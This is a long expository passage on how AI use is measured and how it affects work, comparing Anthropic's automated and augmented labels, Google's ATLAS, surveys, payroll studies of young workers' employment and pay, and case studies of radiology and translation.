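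Another question is how the user and Claude interacted. Anthropic (2026), in *Learning curves*, names five types of interaction, which it groups under the two labels:

| Interaction type | What the user does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automated |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automated |
| Task iteration | Develops the work with Claude over several rounds | Augmented |
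| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmented |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmented |

Suppose the lawyer in the invented firm pastes a supplier contract into Claude, asks for a list of the clauses that depart from the firm's standard terms, and ends the session once she has it. This session counts as automated because it is directive. The next day she shares a liability clause she has drafted, asks how the supplier might object, rewrites it, and works through two more versions with Claude. This is task iteration, so it counts as augmented.

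If the lawyer had asked Claude to shorten the list in the first session, the session would have counted as a feedback loop, which is still a form of automation. Anthropic's own example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Both feedback loops and task iteration can take several messages, so Claude has to judge how much the user contributed to the work. Claude also has no record of what happens after the session, so the label would be the same whether the lawyer spent an hour checking the list or forwarded it to the client unread.

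### From early 2025 to early 2026

On Claude.ai, where people talk to Claude directly, the split has stayed fairly close to even. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, compares three samples:

| Data from | Augmented | Automated | Directive sessions (part of automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

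Claude could not classify the remaining few percent. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the augmented share was 53 percent in February 2026.

When automated use overtook augmented use in August 2025, Anthropic thought better models and more experienced users might explain it. By November, augmented use was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory of earlier conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still believes the underlying trend is towards automation, because the automated share was higher in November than in January. The evidence for any trend is weak with so few samples.

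The share of feedback loops, calculated by subtracting directive sessions from all automated ones, fell from 14 percent in January to 10 percent in August, then rose to 13 percent. Some of the growth in directive use may therefore have come from people who already handed tasks over and no longer had to ask for corrections, but this could explain at most 4 of the 12 percentage points.

The later samples also include many conversations that are not professional work. In February 2026, 42 percent of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and 12 percent were for coursework. A student's request for an explanation of photosynthesis, for example, counts toward the augmented share.

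Businesses mostly use Claude through an application programming interface, or API, where their software sends the requests, often with nobody there to reply. Anthropic (2025) classified 77 percent of this use as automated in its September report. The share was 75 percent in November, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Between November and February, the share of API traffic devoted to sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled. So did the share devoted to monitoring financial markets and proposing trades.

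The automated share of API traffic fell sharply in February 2026. Anthropic gave no reason, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The likely cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by then accounted for much of the API traffic in the sample. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. A request from the middle of a long job may therefore look like one step in a collaboration, so the fall is poor evidence that businesses were automating less.

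Coding has also been moving from Claude.ai to the API, which can hide a rise in automation. If the automated share stayed at its November 2025 level of 45 percent on Claude.ai and 75 percent in the API, an increase in the API's share of sessions from 20 to 80 percent would raise the overall automated share from 51 to 69 percent. Data from Claude.ai alone would not show this 18-point rise.

### When people use agents

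In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared chat with agents by having Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much freedom each session gave the AI to make its own decisions. Translations and calculations scored low, because the request largely determines the answer, while websites and presentations scored high. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary conversations for 26 of the 31 types of output.

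The clearest example is writing a blog post or article. Although the requests were similar, the median conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Across all sessions, the average difference in autonomy was a more modest 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that came from people delegating more of the work within the same kinds of task, and the rest from their using Claude Code to make different things.

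Claude Code users were also more likely to choose the most capable models. But among sessions that used Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people may choose Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole task. In that case, giving every chat user an agent would increase delegation by less than the comparison suggests.

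A person who writes only one prompt can still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change and what code to write.

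This is close to the partnership Licklider proposed in 1960, except that he expected the computer to do the routine work. Claude now makes many decisions that would have required a programmer's skill a few years ago.

People who knew more about the task delegated more with each prompt. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge also met the strictest test of success about twice as often as those by novices. The knowledge that mattered was of the problem, not necessarily of programming. For example, an accountant who has never used Python may know exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts.

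In chat, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to iterate and less likely to hand tasks over. Experience with Claude differs from knowledge of a task, so the two results don't conflict. But together they mean that we can't tell from a high automated share whether the use is skilled.

As work moves to agents, the automated share will probably rise even if people continue to set the goals. We can't tell from the 70 percent figure how long they will, because it excludes sessions that run without a person present, a substantial part of Claude Code's use.

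People may also be unable to check everything they delegate. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work, which is a new task.

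### Why other counts differ

Google found much less automation. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed about 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. These came from the Gemini app, Google's AI search and the free part of its API. The researchers sorted the work-related ones by what the user seemed to want:

- **Task automation:** the AI does the core task, or a major part of it, from end to end.
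- **Partial drafting and generation:** the AI produces a draft or component that still needs substantial work.
- **Review and refinement:** the AI edits or checks something a person has made.
- **Ideation and strategy:** the AI helps the user think a problem through.
- **Information retrieval and learning:** the AI answers factual questions or teaches the user how to do something.

Task automation accounted for less than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as analysis and design, and more than 25 percent of those about routine cognitive work, such as data entry. Weighting these figures by the number of conversations of each kind gives an overall share of roughly one in eight. In the median occupation with any recorded use, people also used Gemini for only 21 percent of the occupation's tasks.

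Axios' *Google* (2026) describes these results as similar in direction to earlier research by Anthropic and OpenAI, although Anthropic reported more automation. Much of that difference comes from the definitions. Anthropic would count the lawyer's list of unusual clauses as automated because she delegated the task, while Google would probably count it as partial drafting because she still has to turn the list into advice.

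Google also labelled groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that one group can contain several aims. If 30 percent of the conversations in every group were attempts at automation, and each group were labelled with its most common aim, the results could show no automation at all.

The mix of products also affects how much automation ATLAS records. People often go to a search tool to look something up, which Google does not count as automation. ATLAS leaves out the content of paid API requests, Google's office software and its coding agent. Anthropic's figures suggest that automation is most common in these kinds of use, so ATLAS may miss much of it. Iscenko and colleagues report no evidence in their data that AI is about to cause massive automation of white-collar work. This is weak reassurance because the data excludes these products,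 and the researchers warn that businesses' use may be under-represented.

Surveys can cover every AI product a person uses. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,106 employed American adults about ten common tasks. Among people who did each task, the share who used AI for it ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing software. Most of those who used AI said it helped with only part of the work.

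| Source and date of data | What it counts as automated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Conversations in which the user hands over a task | 45% |
| Anthropic's API, November 2025 | Requests that fit the same description | 75% |
| ATLAS, April 2026 | Conversations in groups that mainly aim to have AI do a task end to end | Under 10% of non-routine cognitive work; over 25% of routine cognitive work |
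| Epoch AI, July 2026 | Workers who say AI does most or all of a task | 10% for designing software; under 7% for each other task |

These shares have different denominators. An accountant who gives AI half of every tax return could add dozens of automated sessions to Anthropic's count and still truthfully tell Epoch AI that AI does only part of the task. A large share of sessions can therefore be automated even if only a small share of whole tasks is.

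Workers in the survey reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks in which AI did part of the work and 53 percent of those in which it did most or all of it. They reported that about one task in six took longer with AI. These reports may be wrong, since METR's programmers felt faster while working more slowly. People may also delegate more when they are trying to save time.

Workers used 66 percent of AI outputs with no more than minor edits, but only 6 percent unchanged. Unedited output was far more common in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where about two-thirds of ChatGPT users submitted it. But a worker may report a minor edit after changing only a greeting.

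### How professionals describe their own use

Anthropic (2025) compared its usage records with professionals' own accounts in a study published that December. It built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, in which Claude conducts a 10- to 15-minute interview and adapts its questions to the answers. Anthropic used it to interview 1,250 people: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. They were recruited through websites that offer small paid tasks, but all had another main job.

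In these interviews, 65 percent of the professionals described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 percent as automation. In Anthropic's latest records of Claude use at the time, from August 2025, 47 percent of use was augmentation and 49 percent was automation. The professionals described their use as considerably more collaborative than those records suggested.

Anthropic offers several explanations for why the people it interviewed described more collaborative use than its records show. They may differ from Claude's users, or use other AI products for some of their work. They may edit Claude's answers after the session, which wouldn't appear in the records. They may also describe their habits inaccurately, or see their use as more collaborative than it is.

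Part of the gap may be due to timing. Augmented use was 52 percent in the November records, which Anthropic published a month after the interviews. Using that figure would have reduced the gap from 18 points to 13.

The interview figure is also a share of people, while the records figure is a share of conversations. Suppose every professional shares the work with AI in six out of ten conversations and hands it over in the other four. All of them could truthfully say that AI's main role is augmentation, so the interviews would show 100 percent augmentation and the records 60 percent. The gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own use.

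Editing after the session is a less convincing explanation. Epoch AI's survey suggests that most people edit what AI gives them, but usually only a little, so the result is still mostly the AI's work.

The interviews also give some evidence that people overestimate their own part in the work. All 125 creative professionals wanted to remain in control of their work, but many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the balance at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Social pressure may make people reluctant to admit this, since 69 percent of the general group mentioned a stigma around using AI at work. A fact-checker kept quiet about using AI after a colleague said they hated it. People who face that stigma have a reason to stress their own contribution, even when the interviewer is an AI.

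### What the labels miss

Whether a session counts as automated or augmented depends only on how the AI and its user interact, but the session may also affect how much work other people get. One creative director told Anthropic Interviewer that "my gain is another creative's loss", because a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day no longer got the work. The director must have used another company's AI, since Claude does not produce images. But if Anthropic's labels applied to image generators, an afternoon spent refining a picture with one would count as augmented use even if it replaced the photographer.

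Conversely, automating a task can augment the person who used to do it. Another photographer in the study had AI do routine editing, which cut clients' wait for their pictures from 12 weeks to about three. The photographer could then make careful adjustments that they previously had no time for.

Epoch AI's survey comes closer to measuring the effect on colleagues. Twenty percent of respondents said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common was data analysis, which 7.1 percent of respondents named.

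This does not mean that one worker in five has replaced somebody, because ten people on a team could all report the same task, and the coworker who used to do it may have moved on to other work. But the survey included only people with jobs, so it would have missed a contractor who lost all their work. Epoch AI cautions that moving tasks to AI does not necessarily displace workers.

The labels are therefore a poor guide to demand for labour, although economists have applied them to payroll records because they had nothing better. Even a perfect record of who did what in a session would not show who would have done the work without AI.

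The companies are also measuring their own products, and they choose both the questions and the data. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses that want to automate work and to professionals who want help with theirs, so it could benefit from either result. Google has an interest in showing that its AI helps workers without replacing them. These interests don't prove that the figures are wrong, and both companies describe their methods in detail. Anthropic also checked some of its labels against automatic logs, which showed that code had changed in more than 90 percent of the Claude Code sessions its model had classified as writing or changing code. There is no similar log for checking whether a person was collaborating or delegating.

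In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use its data to answer their own questions. One of them, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, studied roughly 250,000 conversations. In over half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word.

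Those two groups of conversations must overlap. If the shares were exactly 50 and 75 percent, at least a quarter of all conversations would belong to both groups, meaning that a person delegated a consequential task but was still in charge of it. Anthropic labels each of these conversations as either automated or augmented, but not both.

The outside researchers were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked, but they could not read the conversations either. They tested their questions on a public set of chats, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's staff refine a question over several weeks before they rely on the answers. A small change in a question's wording can move a conversation from one category to another, so a shift of a few points between two reports may be caused as much by the classifier as by changes in how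 people use Claude.

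## Employment and pay records

Payroll, tax and census records show who has a job and what it pays, including for people who never use AI. This makes them the most direct evidence on demand for workers, whereas records of AI use can't show whether an employer hired fewer people because of it. Many things besides AI affect employment and pay, however, and most of the argument over these records is about separating AI's effect from the others.

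### The gap for young workers

Much of the debate about entry-level jobs goes back to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The November 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

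Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the data to June 2026 and adopted a simpler measure. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure, using the 2023 scores based on GPT-4, and compare the top two fifths with the other three. This is difference-in-differences again, with occupations in place of individual workers. If each group had 1,000 young workers when ChatGPT appeared, the paper's percentages would give these figures:

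| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

If the more exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 1,100 young workers. They had 210 fewer, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025 on the same measure. The earlier 16 percent figure is not comparable because it came from a different calculation.

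Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the occupations more exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent over the same period. If these occupations were simply in decline, employment of older workers should have lagged too.

A shortfall of 19 percent does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. If 100 people in the example had become nursing aides instead of programmers, one group would have shrunk to 900 and the other grown to 1,100. The shortfall would be 18 percent even though everyone had a job. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. Employment across all ages rose by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which shows no sign of widespread displacement.

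The comparison also assumes that, without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally fast in both groups. The 19 percent would include the effect of anything else that hurt young office workers more than young nursing aides after 2022. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

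### Fewer hires

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. One would expect this if companies were automating junior work but preferred not to dismiss anyone.

One would also expect this pattern in a sluggish job market, because a general slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, does the most harm to people who don't have a job yet. In ADP's data, hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes low hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

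Census Bureau records also show fewer hires. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because hiring began to fall immediately. The speed makes the drop harder to attribute to AI, since few companies could have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within months. Some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, in which case AI would have reduced hiring before it automated any work.

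Unemployment figures are less alarming than the hiring figures. According to Axios, 5.6 percent of recent American graduates were unemployed in December 2025, compared with 4.2 percent of all workers. That gap was close to the widest on record, but Axios judged the evidence on AI's role inconclusive. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in summer 2026, when a new class of graduates entered the market. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase that summer.

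Both findings can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop is counted neither in the exposed occupation nor among the unemployed.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, so the increases could have reduced hiring at about the same time as any effect from AI. Zanna Iscenko, who also worked on Google's ATLAS study, and Fabien Curto Millet raised this objection in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group.

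Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. In their August paper, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 18 percentage points after allowing for this sensitivity. The gap also kept growing after rates stabilised and began to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. Tucker used a different method and estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025.

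Another possible explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points in 2020 relative to the least exposed, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of the boom, but the other 17 put these workers well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The gap is also not specific to the technology industry, where over-hiring got most attention. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it, and leaving out technology companies makes it only slightly smaller.

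Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They applied the same exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, when generative AI did not exist. After those recessions, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 15 and 18 percent, relative to other industries and to older workers. The recent decline, calculated the same way, is 16 percent. Young people's employment in exposed industries therefore seems to fall disproportionately whenever hiring is weak.

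In the two earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but recently their employment seems to have grown slightly. That fits the idea that AI replaces junior workers' tasks and helps senior workers, but the growth estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Education is the hardest explanation to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. In an alternative sample of firms, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remainder could be due to chance. If the pandemic left recent graduates worse prepared, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates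 with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. They also find a gap among young workers in occupations with few graduates, which poor university preparation would not explain.

Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI exposure and reduced junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as ADP's data allowed and got the opposite result. AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires, and remote work mattered little. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 in occupations that allow remote work.

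### How large the gap is

The estimates depend heavily on the data and on what researchers compare:

| Source | Comparison | Fall for young workers |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, to June 2026 | Top two fifths of occupations with the other three | 19% |
| ADP, to June 2026 | Top and bottom fifths within the same firm | 5–7% |
| Census Bureau records, Tucker | Most exposed fifth of industries, ten quarters after ChatGPT | 12% |
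| Census Bureau records, Meng and Chen | Exposed with other industries, young with older workers, to late 2025 | 16% |
| Current Population Survey, Meng and Chen | Exposed with other occupations, young with older workers, to September 2026 | 12%, or 2% with a different weighting |

The second row matters most for the paper's original claim. Comparing jobs within the same company prevents one company's bad year from looking like an effect of AI, and the 16 percent reported in November 2025 came from this kind of comparison. In the new version, with improved data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 7 percent under one rule for choosing firms. Under the stricter rule used in the August 2025 version, the estimate has fallen from 11 percent to about 5 percent and could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up better, at 11 to 12 percent.

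In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 in the within-firm comparison, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later start is more consistent with AI being a cause, because the systems of 2024 could do more junior work than those of 2022.

ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, compared with 13 in ADP's data. The two sources differ most in education, health care and public administration. They nearly match in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 21 and 23 points. The evidence of a gap is therefore better for many professions than for the economy as a whole.

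### Borrowed labels

Both versions of *Canaries* report that declines are concentrated in occupations where AI use is mostly automated. ADP doesn't record how people use AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this information from the Anthropic Economic Index. For each occupation, they calculated the shares of related Claude sessions that Anthropic had labelled as automated and as augmented, then compared those shares with employment.

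Among workers aged 22 to 25, each additional standard deviation of automated use was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in employment. Later releases of the index gave a figure of 8 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one week of chats. Augmented use had no clear association with employment in this age group. Among workers aged 41 to 49, it was associated with about 2 percent more employment.

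These results are harder to interpret than they look. The people in the labelled conversations may not have worked in the occupation. Reduced hiring may also have caused the automated use, rather than the reverse. For example, a senior programmer whose company has stopped hiring juniors may give Claude the tasks juniors would have done. The main labels also date from early 2025, more than two years after the start of the period over which the paper measures employment.

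The August 2026 paper also renames augmented use "complementary usage". The name implies higher demand for workers, which is what the comparison is meant to test. But collaborative use can also leave less work for colleagues.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. This is some evidence that AI caused the decline, because interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. But tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad or to do without. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in public survey data, though their estimate was imprecise and sensitive to trends from before ChatGPT. This evidence does not support telling companies that collaborative use of AI will protect junior jobs.

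### Denmark

Exposure scores measure where AI could be useful, but Danish data show which workplaces adopted it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, law, software development and teaching. Official records provided data on their monthly earnings and hours through December 2024.

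Chatbot adoption was widespread. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the study, reports that 43 percent of workers had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots, while 6 percent faced a ban. Where employers encouraged use, offered training and provided their own chatbot, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot and 28 percent did so daily.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned 9 percent more before ChatGPT existed. After subtracting this earlier difference, Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of daily users and of people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day.

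Young workers' share of employment fell in several of these occupations, as in the United States. The decline was about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8 percent, and it was no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an additional fall of more than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Because those workplaces make up 43 percent of the total, their adoption of chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points, or about a quarter of the decline.

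This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the loss of junior jobs, because it compares employers who adopted AI with those who didn't. The comparison is limited, however, because about 40 percent of workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to support their use, which makes the two groups of workplaces more alike. It also wouldn't detect a hiring freeze that affected both groups, which could happen if companies everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work.

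The dates matter even more, because the Danish records end in December 2024, before agents were in common use, and the within-firm decline in ADP's data only becomes notable during 2024. The two studies therefore overlap for about one relevant year. Near-zero effects from 2024 chatbots are weak evidence about companies where agents now write most of the code.

### Adopters elsewhere and freelancers

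Other studies of adopting firms have conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite a study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted generative AI. They also cite a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues that found adopters of Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters from AI skills in job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that this may be a poor guide to who uses general tools such as chatbots. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may also be changing its workforce in other ways.

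ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match companies to their use of AI. They compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. States differ in many other ways, so this comparison adds only a little to the evidence that AI caused the decline.

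Most of these data leave out freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Ole Teutloff and colleagues studied job postings on a large online freelancing platform. After ChatGPT's launch, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below the expected trend, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

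These effects are much larger than anything in the Danish records. A short freelance job is often close to a single task, which a client can give to AI without reorganising anything, so one would expect automating tasks to reduce demand for people in freelance markets first. The study covers early chatbots and one platform, so it can't show how much of the lost work moved elsewhere.

### Pay

Employers seem to have changed how many young people they hire more than what they pay them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other occupations at any age. Inflation-adjusted starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but not only for the young. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are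 often large in the most exposed professions. Tucker found that earnings growth slowed slightly for young workers in the most exposed industries.

Autor and Thompson expected junior engineers to see lower pay and possibly higher employment. Instead, after ChatGPT appeared, young software developers' employment fell, while their pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time. Their pay could have risen faster because companies mostly stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which raises the average pay of those who remain. Wages also tend to change slowly, so the prediction about pay could still come true.

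Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report the opposite pattern. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's records to measure exposure to AI. They estimate that real wage growth declined 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI instead of cutting staff.

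Both authors work for Apollo Global Management, an investment company, and investors have a stake in whether companies profit from AI. The paper estimates a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the estimate seems to describe lower wages, not just slower wage growth. The effect is concentrated among the lowest earners, at 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners show no significant change. AI might weaken the position of low-paid workers most, but their pay had also risen unusually fast when staff were scarce after the pandemic, and a return to normal could produce a similar pattern.

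Academic work on pay is divided too. In *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), José Azar and colleagues argue that exposure to AI has already reduced pay. The Danish study, which followed individual workers and had data on which of them used AI, found no such effect. Its evidence is better for the period it covers, because an occupation's average wage can change when people enter or leave it, even if no individual's pay does. But it can't rule out a fall in American wages in 2025, after its records end.

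### Inside an unchanged job

Occupation was the only official measure that changed in the Danish study. By the end of 2024, chatbot users had shifted more of their working time into new occupations than non-users had, a difference of about 4 percent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Some of this extra growth is not due to AI, since people often change occupation to earn more. Switching was most common in IT support and office work, where newcomers don't need a formal qualification and can choose their own tools. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may supply some of the expertise that newcomers lack.

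Most of what AI changed did not appear in the official records. In the survey, 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 8 percent where employers did nothing to promote them. Teachers, for example, now check homework for signs of AI, but a teacher who does this appears in the payroll data as the same full-time employee on the same salary as before. Such data can show falling demand for a group of workers, but not whether AI has made the remaining work more skilled or left people to correct its drafts.

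## Case studies of occupations and companies

Teachers' jobs may have changed since 2022 even if their payroll records have not, and case studies can show how. Researchers who follow one occupation or company closely can see which tasks AI took over first, what people did with their time afterwards, and whether employers then hired more or fewer of them. Case studies are good evidence of how these changes happen and in what order, but they don't reliably show how common a pattern is, partly because people tend to write about striking cases.

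### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that AI would overtake them within five years. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* gives his range as five to ten years. Both deadlines have now passed. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and the US government projects that their employment will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

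Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology* reports that regulators had cleared 1,400 AI medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. It also concludes that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. But hospitals do not necessarily use the cleared products, and most of these products do one narrow task, such as flagging a possible brain bleed so that a doctor looks at that scan first.

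AI has taken over part of the work of finding and measuring abnormalities on scans. Radiologists still do the other tasks, including advising surgeons, and can be sued if a report they sign misses a tumour. A hospital that let software sign reports would have to take on that risk itself or persuade the software company to accept it. Liability can therefore keep a person in the job even where they add little to the accuracy of the reading.

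Demand for scans explains much of the rest. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that the American population is ageing, cancer rates are rising, and the country needs more scans than its radiologists can handle. Suppose reading scans takes 60 percent of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time, so each scan needs 30 percent less work. If the number of scans grows 4 percent a year, total work returns to its old level in about nine years.

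So far, AI has probably saved much less time than that. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed by Issue Number One, compares medical AI to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. He expects the technology to get there eventually.

The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, while developing its own AI tools. But the need for scans would have grown without AI, and a shortage of radiologists can also come from training too few doctors, which weakens radiology as an example of AI complementing professionals. The case shows that AI can become very good at an occupation's best-known task without reducing employment, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth.

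It also doesn't show what would happen if hospitals let AI read some scans alone. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays suggested that a hospital should usually give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both. If the law and insurers allowed AI to read routine scans alone, radiologists would lose that work, and their numbers would depend on how fast the rest of their work grew.

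### Translation

Translators faced this change much earlier, because machine translation was in wide use years before ChatGPT. Software now produces the first draft, and many translators are left with post-editing, which means correcting that draft instead of writing their own. This resembles the arrangement that Licklider refused to count as symbiosis, although the comparison is weaker when the editor rewrites half the text.

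Agencies generally pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. Suppose a translator used to translate 2,500 words a day at 12 cents each, and can now post-edit 5,000 words a day at 6 cents. She earns $300 a day either way, but needs twice as many words to fill her week. If her clients send only 40 percent more, she has 30 percent fewer days of work and earns 30 percent less. A study that measured only productivity would still count her as augmented, because her output per hour has doubled.

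The limited evidence on income points the same way. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Members chose whether to respond, and those who had lost work had more reason to, so these figures may be too high.

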